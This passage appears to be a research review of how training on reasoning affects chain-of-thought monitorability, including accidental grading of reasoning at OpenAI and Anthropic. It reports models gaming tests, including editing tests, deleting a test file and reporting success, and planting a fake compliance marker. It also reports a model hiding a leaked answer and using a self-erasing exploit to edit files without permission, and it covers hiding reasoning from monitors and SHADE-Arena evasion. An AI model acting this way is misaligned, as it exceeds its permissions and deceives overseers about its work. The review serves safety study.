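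They also studied inoculation prompting, in which developers add a prompt during training that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, then remove it after training. This is roughly the reverse of removing an instruction to hack, and it aims to make the model misbehave only when the prompt is present. It stopped the malicious answers to ordinary questions, but prompts similar in form to the training prompt could bring them back, even when their meaning was the opposite. Including reasoning traces in the training data made this less common but did not eliminate it. Kutasov and colleagues report a related effect, in which training on exemplary responses reduced misbehaviour more when an instruction to stop at nothing came before the responses.

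Good behaviour can also fade. De la Fuente and Conmy studied a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had made less inclined to harm people to protect itself, by training it on Claude's reasoning from a philosophy of impermanence. Further training on harmless, unrelated data could erase this effect without reducing the model's general ability. The effect lasted better when the original training had also included ordinary answers written by the model itself. Together with Kutasov's finding that improvements survived reinforcement learning, this suggests that durability depends heavily on how the model is trained.

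### Supplying good reasoning and punishing bad reasoning

Supporters of training on reasoning argue that ordinary training, which grades a model's actions, can't control why the model took them, since the same action may come from a good motive or a bad one. Visible reasoning is the one place where a developer can reach some of the process that leads to an action. If the action depends on the reasoning, teaching better reasons should lead to better actions in situations the training did not cover.

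A penalty on bad reasoning relies on the same mechanism but gives the model less to learn from, because it discourages some sentences without showing what to think instead. If cheating still earns a reward, the model can collect the reward and avoid the penalty by cheating without mentioning it. Fine-tuning on good reasoning followed by good actions doesn't create this incentive to conceal, because it doesn't reward hidden cheating.

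Training on reasoning that expresses different motives may still teach the model only to sound principled. Fine-tuning changes the weights in whatever way most easily makes the example text more likely, which need not make the model decide as a sincere author of that text would. The model could learn to recite rules and then act much as it did before training. The risk grows if reinforcement learning follows, as in deliberative alignment, because the model is then rewarded for satisfying a grader. OpenAI concedes that a model that has stopped scheming looks the same from the outside as one that has learned to hide it better.

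Thezvi makes a related objection in *On Deliberative Alignment*. Reasoning about rules helps a model that already wants to follow them and sometimes makes mistakes, but in a model with bad aims, more careful reasoning about the rules would serve those aims. Thezvi expects the method to work well against users who try to trick a model, but thinks it offers no protection against a model that has its own reasons to deceive.

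People who accept some training on reasoning still disagree about how to do it. A cautious version would use it early, before the model knows much about its own training, and only for important matters such as its goals. It would select good traces from those the model already writes rather than have somebody else rewrite them. De la Fuente and Conmy's results show a drawback of that caution. Their small model learned the intended trait less well when it rewrote its own reasoning than when a stronger model did the rewriting, though the stronger model's rewrites reduced its accuracy on graduate-level science questions more.

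### Looking for the change inside the model

Nearly all of this evidence is about what models write and do. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, also compared activations before and after training. They fine-tuned six small chat models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) on safety reasoning from seven reasoning models, which were not always larger. The chat models learned to reason in the new style but still gave some unsafe responses.

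For each response, the researchers ran the same text through the trained model and the original one, and measured how closely the activations at the last token pointed in the same direction:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{h_{\text{trained}} \cdot h_{\text{original}}}{\|h_{\text{trained}}\|\,\|h_{\text{original}}\|}$$

Unsafe responses had higher similarity scores than safe ones. Picking the least similar of eight responses cut the attack success rate by about 28% to 35% on average, depending on the test. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the unsafe behaviour comes from the original model and persists despite the new reasoning.

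The measurement shows an internal difference that goes with behaviour, but it is less clear that an old motive caused that behaviour. An unsafe answer is the kind of text the original model would have written, so the two models would probably process it similarly whatever had caused it. The last token also comes after the response is complete, too late to show how the model chose its answer. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) cites other evidence that activations involved in reasoning interact with those that represent safety. That makes it plausible that training on reasoning can alter safety behaviour, for better or worse, but it doesn't identify a change of motive.

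Swapping reasoning traces between the original and trained models would test this more directly. If the original GPT-4o-mini hacked more when it continued from the trained model's reasoning, the new text would be enough to cause the extra hacking. If the trained model hacked more even when it continued from the original's reasoning, or when it had to write the program immediately, training would have changed something besides the text. The same swap with o3 could show whether it stays honest because of the rules quoted in its reasoning.

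## Penalising bad reasoning, or only bad outputs, during reinforcement learning

A developer who reads "let's hack" in a model's reasoning could lower the model's reward whenever such a line appears. OpenAI tried this on a coding agent, as Baker, Huizinga and colleagues reported in March 2025 in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. The agent cheated less than one trained without the penalty, but it still cheated often, and its reasoning hardly ever revealed the cheating.

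### Monitoring without a penalty

The researchers first tested how well GPT-4o could spot cheating by a stronger model, OpenAI's most advanced at the time. GPT-4o read the stronger model's work while OpenAI trained that model on programming tasks. The stronger model had to change a program so that it passed a set of unit tests, which are small automatic checks.

During training, the agent discovered that it could pass almost every task by either ending the program before all the tests had run or making the tests skip themselves. Searching the code afterwards for certain strings revealed both tricks, so the researchers could check GPT-4o's verdicts. GPT-4o caught 95% of these cases when it could read the agent's reasoning, but only 60% when it saw just the actions and outputs.

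### Adding the penalty

For the penalty experiment, the researchers used a less advanced agent and deliberately left it able to edit the tests, although its prompt told it not to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed all the tests as the agent left them but failed at least one of the original tests. This count misses other kinds of cheating, such as hard-coding the expected answers.

GPT-4o now read only the reasoning. One agent was rewarded for passing the tests. Its cheating increased steadily, and GPT-4o caught nearly all of it from about halfway through training. Another agent was rewarded only if it passed the tests and GPT-4o found nothing suspicious in its reasoning. This agent produced more honest solutions throughout training and cheated less, but the share of its cheating that GPT-4o caught fell to almost zero. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*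 (2025), which announced the work, states that penalising bad thoughts "doesn't stop the majority of misbehavior".

The announcement includes a trace from each agent. The agent without the penalty wrote that it could skip all the tests, then did so. The penalised agent wrote at length about where a counter in the program might go wrong before proposing to fix the counter or adapt the test. It then removed the check from the test.

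Baker and colleagues also tried using GPT-4o only as a filter. They drew up to 32 solutions from an agent and kept the first whose reasoning GPT-4o accepted. Early in training, the penalised agent still did better, solving more problems honestly with no more cheating among its accepted solutions than the unpenalised agent. About a quarter of the way through, cheating rose quickly among the penalised agent's accepted solutions but stayed low among the unpenalised agent's. Midway through training, however, the filter often rejected all 32 of the unpenalised agent's solutions.

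When the researchers contrast light and strong pressure, they mean how long the agent trained against the monitor, not the size of the penalty. A developer could in principle stop at the best moment, but finding it requires a measure of cheating that doesn't rely on the reasoning. The researchers had one because they had built the trap themselves. OpenAI therefore advises developers against strong pressure on the reasoning and suggests that a separate model could prepare a cleaned-up summary for users. (OpenAI and Anthropic have since graded the reasoning of some released models by mistake.)

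The cheating in this experiment was very simple, and a monitor that saw the agent's actions could have noticed the edited test. A more complicated cheat might have required written planning, so the result shows that a penalty can stop a model's visible reasoning from reflecting its behaviour when that behaviour needs little text.

### Why cheating can fall and then return

The same penalty can help at first and fail later. In an example with invented numbers, honest work passes the tests 40% of the time and earns an average reward of 0.4. Cheating passes 80% of the time, but the penalty cuts its average reward to 0.05 if the reasoning reveals it. If the reasoning doesn't reveal it, cheating earns the full 0.8.

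At the start, the model works honestly 30% of the time and cheats openly in nearly all other cases. In one attempt in 10,000, it cheats without mentioning it in its reasoning. Each round of training multiplies each option's share by one plus its reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

| Round | Honest work | Cheating, revealed in the reasoning | Cheating, not revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
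| 0 | 30.0% | 69.99% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 88.1% | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 94.5% | 0.7% | 4.8% |
| 30 | 61.5% | under 0.1% | 38.5% |
| 40 | 11.4% | under 0.1% | 88.6% |

Over the first 20 rounds, total cheating falls from 70% to about 5%. Unrevealed cheating earns the most reward from the start, but it is too rare to affect the total until honest work has replaced open cheating. Someone who read only the reasoning would see steady improvement through all 40 rounds. If the model had never tried unrevealed cheating, training would have kept moving it towards honest work.

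Unlike the model in this example, OpenAI's agent didn't end up cheating nearly all the time. One likely reason is that honest solutions and cheats get the same reward if they pass the tests, so training doesn't favour cheating on problems the agent can already solve honestly.

### The penalty in open models

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on 7-billion-parameter Qwen models and published exact rates in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. They gave the models three kinds of task, each with a flaw in the grading.

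On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the grader ran two tests that the model could see, and the researchers held back a third to detect code written only to pass those two. On BigMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the grader accepted either the right answer or any negative number. The last task was to translate mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The grader checked only that the translation was valid Lean, so a trivial statement would pass.

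Monitor accuracy in the table is how often the monitor was right about whether a solution was a hack. All figures come from the end of training.

| Task | Hacking, no penalty | Hacking, penalty | Monitor accuracy, no penalty | Monitor accuracy, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 95.7% | 72.0% | 92.5% | 28.5% |
| BigMath | 99.1% | 96.9% | 31.9% | 6.4% |
| Lean | 85.1% | 98.4% | 16.0% | 0.8% |

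The MBPP results resemble OpenAI's. Hacking fell for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then returned as the model's reasoning stopped revealing it. Hacking still ended lower than without the penalty, and the share of fully correct programs rose from 3% to 25%. But the monitor was only about as accurate as one that approved every solution, which would have been right 28% of the time.

On the other two tasks, the penalty had almost no lasting benefit or did harm. On the Lean task, it left the model hacking more often and producing faithful translations less than 1% of the time, down from 14%. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model showed the same pattern on that task. So OpenAI's finding that the penalty reduced cheating may not hold in general. However, these experiments made hacking easy to discover, because the researchers first trained the MBPP model on examples of hacking and put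 hints about negative answers in the BigMath prompt. The monitor was also a small model.

### How one reward changes both parts

The formula for the training update shows why grading only the output doesn't fully protect the reasoning from these problems.

Let $x$ be the prompt, $c$ the reasoning, $y$ the output and $R$ the total reward. The model writes the reasoning first and then the output, so the average reward is

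$$J = \sum_{c,\,y} p(c \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, c)\; R(c, y)$$

Training changes the weights in the direction that raises $J$, which is its gradient. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, that gradient is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,R(c,y)\,\big(\nabla \log p(c \mid x) + \nabla \log p(y \mid x, c)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the model's own attempts. The first gradient inside the brackets is the change in the weights that would make this reasoning more likely, and the second is the change that would make this output more likely after it. The same number, $R$, multiplies both. That number combines everything the developer grades:

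$$R = R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{output}}$$

Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for completing a task, but loses 0.5 because its output mentions that it read the answer from a file. Training then applies the total reward of 0.5 to the reasoning as well as the output, although the grader never read the reasoning. Attempts that earned the full 1 have their reasoning reinforced twice as strongly.

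A penalty on the reasoning also changes the outputs, because they now follow different reasoning and because the same weights produce both. The penalty does not act through the second term, since a reward that depends only on the reasoning cancels out of that term when averaged over many outputs that follow the same reasoning. If a plan to cheat makes cheating more likely, training the model not to write the plan should reduce cheating too, as it did early in OpenAI's experiment.

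### Cleaner reasoning from grading outputs alone

Korbak and colleagues predicted that training a model to write outputs that look good could also put pressure on its reasoning, because the same weights produce both. lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues showed this in small experiments and named it feedback spillover in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (July 2025). A fuller study, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

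The researchers identify two ways that penalising only outputs can also change the reasoning, one for each term in the gradient. Reasoning that openly discusses a shortcut makes the output more likely to mention it, so such reasoning tends to earn less reward, and the first term makes it rarer. The second term trains the model to write outputs that look safe, and because the same weights produce the reasoning, the reasoning tends to look safe as well.

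Each route has its own remedy. To block the first, the researchers use separate models for the reasoning and the output, an arrangement they call mind and face. Training the face to write acceptable outputs can't then alter the weights that write the reasoning. To block the second, they use reward targeting, which removes the output penalty from the reasoning's share of the update:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R_{\text{task}}\,\nabla \log p(c \mid x) + \big(R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{output}}\big)\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x, c)\Big]$$

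Using separate models for the reasoning (the "mind") and the output (the "face") would not be enough on its own, because the mind would still lose reward whenever the face wrote a penalised output. If a single model wrote both, reward targeting would still let changes to the output affect the reasoning through the shared weights.

The researchers tested the penalty and the remedies in three settings and averaged ten runs for each result. In the terminal setting, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had to solve a puzzle and submit its answer to a checking script. The correct answer was random, so the only reliable way to find it was to read it in the script. In the derivative setting, a 14-billion-parameter model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial, and it was penalised if its output included the fully expanded derivative. In the hint setting, a 4-billion-parameter model answered questions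 whose correct answer was also random but appeared in a hint.

| Setting | What the output penalty targeted | Effect on the reasoning | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | Mentioning the script or reading its code | Fewer mentions, though the model still submitted the right answer | Mentions remained and reward stayed high |
| Derivative | The expanded derivative | The expanded derivative disappeared | It mostly returned, with the same reward |
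| Hint | Mentioning the hint | Far fewer mentions, though the model still used the hint | Mentions remained, but reward fell close to zero |

According to the paper's abstract, the remedies improve both monitorability and task performance compared with regular training. That is true at best for the first two settings. In the hint setting, each remedy also lowered the reward when used alone.

In the derivative setting, a penalty on the output alone may have changed how the model works out its answer. In the other two settings, the model still relied on the script or the hint after it stopped mentioning it, so only the description changed. But a model that no longer writes the expanded derivative might be using another method, such as the product rule, which doesn't require expanding the polynomial. The researchers accept that this isn't a case of hidden misbehaviour and treat it as a large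 change in the kind of reasoning the model does. The experiment doesn't show whether the model learned a new method or still expands the polynomial without writing it out.

### How much the first experiments proved

The research note used a 4-billion-parameter model. In one test, training penalised the word "detector", which is harmless and useful for the puzzle, and the word sometimes vanished from the reasoning as well. This shows that the penalty can spill over into the reasoning, but it doesn't show concealment. Korbak commented that training against a single word may simply make that word less likely everywhere, and that this wouldn't work for more complicated content.

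The note's harder test resembles the terminal setting. A language model judged whether the agent's explanations mentioned reading the checking script. After training, the agent claimed in most attempts that it couldn't see the script's code, even though it read that code in the same turn. Runs with the penalty also completed the task 11 percentage points less often on average.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, listed several reasons for caution in a comment on the note:

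- The shortcut was easy and probably needed little or no reasoning.
- The model trained on only one task, so it could learn habits specific to that task.
- The researchers had designed the penalty to cause obfuscation. It ignored the command that read the script and graded only the explanation, which made it very close to grading the reasoning itself.
- Honest work could never earn the reward, because the researchers had made the stated puzzle impossible to solve correctly.

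Shah was also not alarmed by the size of the effect. The judge's score for such talk in the reasoning had fallen from about 0.32 to 0.13, with the loss of those 11 points. This could mean that rewards that encourage concealment are a competitive disadvantage, or even that the penalty had reduced some of the bad behaviour.

lukemarks agreed with the caveats but reported a run four times as long, in which the score fell to 0.05 while the model completed the task 87% of the time. The shorter runs had averaged about 83%, so the cost in performance may have been temporary. The researchers hadn't needed to search hard for the effect either. The word penalties were the first ones they tried, and the judge took only a few attempts to set up.

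The later study added new settings, but it still trained each model on a single task, and in the terminal and hint settings the model could reliably earn the reward only by using the script or the hint. Another group has since tested whether the effect carries over to new tasks. They trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen models on multiple-choice questions that leaked which option would earn the reward, and applied the penalty to either the reasoning or a summary written after it. In the clearest runs, the models then followed leaks on a type of task they hadn't trained on, again without mentioning them in the reasoning. They also agreed with users' dangerous medical mistakes in the same way. This suggests that the training changed a lasting disposition, at least in what the models disclose. However, the models could exploit all these tasks without written reasoning.

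### When a penalty conflicts with the task

Rewarding correct steps in mathematics has often improved the reasoning without producing this kind of concealment. Concealment is probably less likely when an accurate account of what the model does can still earn a high score from the grader.

Rewarding a model for reasoning in capital letters shouldn't make its reasoning less accurate, because the model can describe a hack just as openly in capitals. A reward for sound steps in a proof may even help the model reach the right answer. The coding penalty is different because the highest task reward may require cheating, and the monitor penalises any accurate description of the cheating.

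Researchers tested this idea on two tasks, tracking a series of coin flips and inserting a backdoor into code. Monitoring became less reliable only when the two rewards conflicted. Models were also much harder to train with conflicting rewards, which may explain why some earlier attempts to produce obfuscation failed. *Large Language Models Can Learn and Generalize Steganographic Chain-of-Thought Under Process Supervision* (2025) reports that penalising particular reasoning has also led models to encode it in other words.

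By this account, a penalty on bad reasoning is safest when cheating doesn't earn reward. If OpenAI had prevented its agent from editing the tests, the penalty could not have taught it to hide that cheating. Korbak and colleagues also don't rule out this kind of training, noting that supervising the reasoning could make models reason more safely. But a developer rarely knows every flaw in a grader, and the flaws nobody has found create the conflict.

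### Text that training has left behind

The phrase "hiding intent" suggests that the penalised agent plans to cheat and writes innocent reasoning to cover it up. A competing explanation is that much of this reasoning is vestigial. Reinforcement learning makes text more likely if it accompanied high reward, whether or not it caused the reward. A model may therefore learn to produce its answer directly from the prompt while still writing reasoning it no longer uses.

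In one experiment, a model learned to approve or reject loan applications by a hidden rule, such as favouring applicants of one nationality. When researchers made the trained model answer without writing any reasoning, most of its answers stayed the same and its accuracy fell slightly. In an informal experiment with expense claims, a model earned more reward for larger payments but lost some for writing that it planned to lie. It learned to consistently overclaim while writing innocent reasoning, and it still did so when the experimenter deleted that reasoning. The experimenter failed to produce a case in which the cheating both needed written planning and got past the monitor.

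On this view, the penalised coding agent could have produced its long discussion of the counter without a secret plan or even a cover story in mind. Text that looked like ordinary debugging avoided the penalty, so it tended to accompany high reward, and the reward created no pressure to remove it. The invented example above works the same way. Training only selects among the attempts the model happens to make, which doesn't require the model to want to deceive.

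Anwar and colleagues' results without a penalty fit this account well. On BigMath and Lean, monitor accuracy was already low when the reward depended only on the output, not on how it looked. The models wrote what read like sincere attempts, including correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that exploited the grader. Exploiting the grader with a negative number takes no working, so the model could keep its habit of writing out the mathematics. An incentive to hide the hack can't explain this, because there was none. On MBPP, however, the reasoning revealed most hacks until the penalty was added, which shows that the penalty can also remove the evidence.

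OpenAI's penalised agent left out many small words such as "the", which fits the vestigial account less well. The omissions suggest that training favoured brevity, but pressure for brevity should have removed useless passages as well. Very long traces may sometimes have failed because they ran out of time or space, which would favour terse wording without specifically targeting the passages the agent didn't need.

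The two accounts predict different effects from editing. If the innocent text is vestigial, deleting or rewriting it should hardly change the model's behaviour. If the model still uses the text, perhaps to carry information in a form the monitor doesn't recognise, deleting it should make cheating harder. On either account, the reasoning would mislead a reader about what the model was going to do.

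### Signs of cheating in the activations

*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (2026) reproduces obfuscated reasoning in open models, using MBPP and a puzzle that the model can pass only by hacking. Linear probes on the activations at the reasoning tokens still detected most hacks after the monitor had begun to miss them in the text. The activations at the reasoning tokens also became less closely related to those at the answer.

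This suggests that the penalty changed the wording but left some of the process behind the cheating intact. It doesn't prove that the model was planning to cheat as it wrote, because the probe might only be detecting a feature of the prompt, as in the tool-calling experiments. High recall also means little unless the probe gives few false alarms, since a probe that flagged every trace would catch every hack.

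Probes may also depend on the text more than they seem to. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that removing written signs of a behaviour lowered probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points. In models trained to underperform deliberately without mentioning it, a probe reached an AUROC of only 0.51, close to guessing, compared with 0.89 when the written signs were available. A probe that works on today's obfuscated reasoning might therefore fail if further training removed the remaining clues from the text.

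## Reasoning graded by accident at OpenAI and Anthropic

After its experiments with the coding agent, OpenAI advised developers not to put strong pressure on a model's reasoning. Anthropic had a similar policy. In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to Claude Opus 4.5's system card, which describes the model's safety tests, to clarify that the company still did not train on the chain of thought. In 2026, both companies disclosed that they had accidentally graded some models' reasoning.

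### How graders came to see the reasoning

In reinforcement learning, reward code scores each attempt, sometimes by passing it to another language model. To leave the reasoning ungraded, a developer has to keep it out of the reward code's input. If the code for one set of tasks fails to do this, training still runs normally, so the mistake is easy to miss.

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed such an error in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The reward code had access to the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. These episodes involved using a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of problems in science, engineering and mathematics. In some cases, the reasoning also reached preference models, which score responses by predicting how people would rate them. The same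 error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic later reported it in 7.8% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lists two earlier lapses at Anthropic. A separate error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples to grading, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also been open to grading, apparently because staff weren't sure whether they were supposed to prevent it.

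Redwood estimates that someone could have found the larger error in a few hours by reading 100 random inputs to the reward code. If 8% of inputs contain reasoning, the chance of seeing at least one is

$$1 - 0.92^{100} \approx 99.98\%$$

For an error that affects 0.01% of inputs, the chance is only about 1%. Redwood also suggests an automatic check that edits only the reasoning in a sample of episodes and looks for a change in the reward.

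Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) acknowledges errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judges that these errors do not pose a significant safety risk with Mythos Preview, but that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

In its article on Anthropic, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. OpenAI then built a system to detect graded reasoning automatically, ran it on past training runs, and found that graders had seen the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories (complete attempts at a task, including the reasoning). OpenAI investigated the effects and showed Redwood a draft of its report. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences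 of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026) describes and assesses the evidence.

### Seeing the reasoning and scoring it

A grader can see the reasoning without letting it affect the score. Let $r_{\text{blind}}$ be the score an attempt would get from a grader that can't see the reasoning, and $r_{\text{sighted}}$ the score from one that can. The pressure on the reasoning comes from the difference

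$$d = r_{\text{sighted}} - r_{\text{blind}}$$

If $d$ is zero for every attempt, training goes exactly as if the reasoning were hidden. OpenAI deliberately penalised its coding agent by cutting the reward sharply whenever the monitor detected a plan to cheat. A grader that receives the reasoning by accident probably has not been told to judge it, so $d$ may be much smaller.

OpenAI estimated the difference by comparing graders that could see the reasoning with "blind" graders that couldn't. They agreed with each other about as often as two blind graders with slightly different prompts did. This rules out a large effect on typical attempts. But Redwood notes that two blind graders might disagree 3% of the time because of their prompts alone, in which case the test could miss a 1% effect from seeing the reasoning. Redwood wanted OpenAI to publish the average difference in reward divided by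 the reward's standard deviation, which would be more sensitive, although an average can still hide a large effect on a few attempts.

### Monitorability before and after

OpenAI also checked whether the models' reasoning had become less useful to a monitor. It used the score from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a set of tests that the company had introduced in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). OpenAI calls the metric g-mean². In its basic form, it multiplies the share of cases with some property that the monitor catches by the share of cases without the property that it correctly clears:

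$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

A monitor that catches 90% of reward hacks and clears 95% of honest solutions scores 0.855. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest solutions.

The monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the training stages in which graders had seen the reasoning. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score. It did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the evidence for that model is a comparison of earlier and later versions from a single run. Other parts of training could have raised monitorability while the grading lowered it, leaving the score flat.

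In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately graded the reasoning in several training runs to test how much pressure it takes to change that reasoning. The grading did not substantially change the properties OpenAI examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. In all but one of these experiments, the deliberate grading affected more samples than the accidental grading had in any released model.

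That last comparison matters because commercial training runs are so large that even a tiny fraction of one may involve more reinforcement learning than most published studies of obfuscation. OpenAI did not disclose the size of its runs, which is commercially sensitive, but its experiments at least used comparable numbers of affected samples. These experiments don't show that every property of the reasoning would be equally resistant. A model might keep its usual tone under pressure strong enough to stop it from mentioning a particular subject.

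OpenAI concluded that the grading probably had no substantial effect on monitorability. Redwood mostly agrees, and says the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have given it about releasing these models. After Redwood's first draft, OpenAI revised its report to answer all of Redwood's most important questions. Even so, Redwood says the evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

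### How a rare thought could disappear

Redwood's main worry is that training could have removed something too rare for these tests to notice. In its hypothetical example, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentions a misaligned goal, such as gaining power, in 0.1% of the trajectories that the affected grader scores. The grader lowers the reward in those cases and otherwise ignores the reasoning. The share of all trajectories that receive this penalty is

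$$0.015 \times 0.001 = 0.000015$$

or 1.5 in 100,000. (The review prints a figure ten times larger.) Redwood guesses that the training run might have used about ten trillion tokens in total. If so, about 150 million of them would belong to penalised trajectories. With an invented average of 10,000 tokens per trajectory, that would be 15,000 penalised attempts.

In the other trajectories, mentioning the goal would not be penalised, but it wouldn't usually earn extra reward either. The small push against mentioning it would therefore meet little systematic resistance and could add up over the run. Redwood assumes, as a rough rule, that

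$$N_{\text{effective}} \approx \frac{\sigma_{\text{reasoning}}}{\sigma_{\text{total}}}\,N$$

where $N$ is the number of trajectories, $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ is the standard deviation of the reward, and $\sigma_{\text{reasoning}}$ is the standard deviation of the part due to seeing the reasoning. If the ratio is one in 10,000, training on 100 million trajectories would change the reasoning about as much as training on 10,000 trajectories whose reward depended only on the reasoning. Redwood knows of no strong evidence against this rule, but it is an approximation for simple training methods with small updates.

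OpenAI's tests could easily miss such a change. Graders that saw the reasoning would disagree with graders that didn't on only one scored trajectory in a thousand. The monitorability score would hardly change either, because the model would still reveal its reward hacks and the other things the tests look for.

The penalty could teach the model to stop writing about the goal without removing it, just as OpenAI's coding agent kept cheating after its reasoning stopped revealing the cheating. A monitor might still catch the model planning a harmful action, because the training would have changed only what the model wrote about its goals. But developers would lose early evidence that something was wrong with the model, and the goal could spread to later models trained on its outputs.

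Redwood estimates perhaps a 3% chance that the grading suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or other concerning things. It considers it plausible that OpenAI's staff already know this particular problem didn't occur, because they or the models they use to look for anomalies may have read enough trajectories to notice such goals. But the public evidence doesn't rule out the problem. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they considered it unlikely but could not share their reasons.

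### Unwritten thoughts in Mythos Preview

Anthropic did not publish a similar investigation of its own error, but it looked for thoughts in Mythos Preview's activations that were missing from its visible reasoning. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes two main tools for this. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to describe in words the activations at a single token. Its descriptions can include invented details, so Anthropic gives more weight to ideas that recur across many tokens.

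In one training episode, an early version of Mythos Preview used macros in a task that prohibited macros, Python and scripts. It then put an unused variable called "No_macro_used" at the top of its script and set it to "True". The verbalizer described this as a "compliance marker" and a trick to hide the model's intent from automatic checks. The model's text did not discuss a grader.

In another episode, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. When its solution broke a sixth test, the model deleted the file containing that test. It reasoned in writing that removing a file was different from modifying one, and later reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer found thoughts about grading at about 10% of the tokens, including worry about a penalty for deleting tests. The model had an obvious reason to think about rewards, since the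 prompt mentioned them, but it never wrote about them. The autoencoder showed a feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for graders, perhaps because it was too small to learn one.

Anthropic also examined two cover-ups from internal use of early versions. In one, the model found a way to edit files without permission and designed the exploit to erase itself afterwards. A comment in the code explained this as a way to keep later file comparisons clean, but the verbalizer described a "cleanup to avoid detection". In the other, the model accidentally saw the answer to an estimation task in records it was not supposed to read. It submitted that answer with a deliberately widened margin of error, and revealed part of the deception in its reasoning, where it wrote that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

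Such cover-ups were rare, and Anthropic found no clear cases in the final version of the model. Unwritten suspicion of being tested was more common. In Anthropic's automated behaviour tests, excluding scenarios that mentioned testing, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs of this suspicion, and most of those turns did not mention it in writing. Only seven of about 2,700 turns from ordinary internal coding sessions showed it.

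An active secrecy feature doesn't always mean the model intends to deceive. In another session, a safety filter stopped the model from adding a dangerous setting to a script, and the model planned to have the user add it instead. Features for secrecy and policy violations were active, but the verbalizer's descriptions suggested the model considered the workaround legitimate.

These findings also do not show that the unwritten thoughts caused the actions, because Anthropic did not test whether thinking about a grader affected the model's behaviour in the two training episodes. It did run such tests on a feature for unsafe code, in a session where the model was searching for passwords and other credentials. Suppressing the feature made the model work by ordinary means, while strengthening it moderately made the model more likely to refuse. To show that thoughts about graders also affect behaviour,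 researchers would need to suppress them and check whether the model still adds the false marker or deletes the test.

### Other reasons for leaving thoughts out

The graded reasoning might explain these omissions, since a model that loses reward for writing about a grader might learn not to mention it. The macro episode fits this explanation fairly well. The verbalizer's descriptions mention a graphical interface and Open XML, the file format of Microsoft Office documents, so the episode may come from one of the affected areas. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the reward code could see the reasoning in that episode. The deleted test came from a programming task, which was not one of the three areas, so the grading could explain that omission only if its effect spread to other kinds of work.

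Models also leave out important influences without any such error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually failed to mention hints that had changed its answers, and a short thought about a grader may be just as easy to leave unwritten. Mythos Preview's training also included other pressures to keep its reasoning presentable. Early in training, it learned from transcripts of older Claude models, a practice Anthropic traces back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Mythos Preview also sometimes writes text resembling its reasoning in its replies to users, which are graded intentionally, and the effects of that grading could carry over to the reasoning itself.

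Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood thinks Claude models write down much less of their thinking than OpenAI's models do. Greenblatt attributes this largely to Anthropic's training, but suspects that spillover from grading outputs mattered more than accidentally grading the reasoning. Greenblatt also thinks such pressure mostly makes a model less likely to write down thoughts it doesn't need to write, and does little to improve its ability to think without writing.

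Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at keeping a secret while it reasoned. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it reasoned at length, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic considers it plausible that the accidental grading affected such abilities. But Opus 4.6 had been through the same error and still scored about 0%, so the error can't by itself explain the difference. Greater general ability is another possible explanation. Mythos Preview was not consistently better at Anthropic's other tests of secrecy. Opus 4.6, for example, was better at protecting a password when an investigator tried to extract it over a long conversation.

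Anthropic argues that Mythos Preview still can't do much complex reasoning without writing it down, because activations alone allow only a limited number of steps. Paraphrasing the written reasoning did not lower the model's mathematics scores, so it probably wasn't using a hidden code in mathematics. Meaningless filler such as repeated counting did help the model a little, whereas rows of dots did not help Lanham's chat model. This suggests that Mythos Preview can do some useful computation unrelated to the words it writes, though Anthropic expects that computation to be mostly parallel rather than a long chain of steps. These limits would not prevent the model from briefly considering a grader without writing about it.

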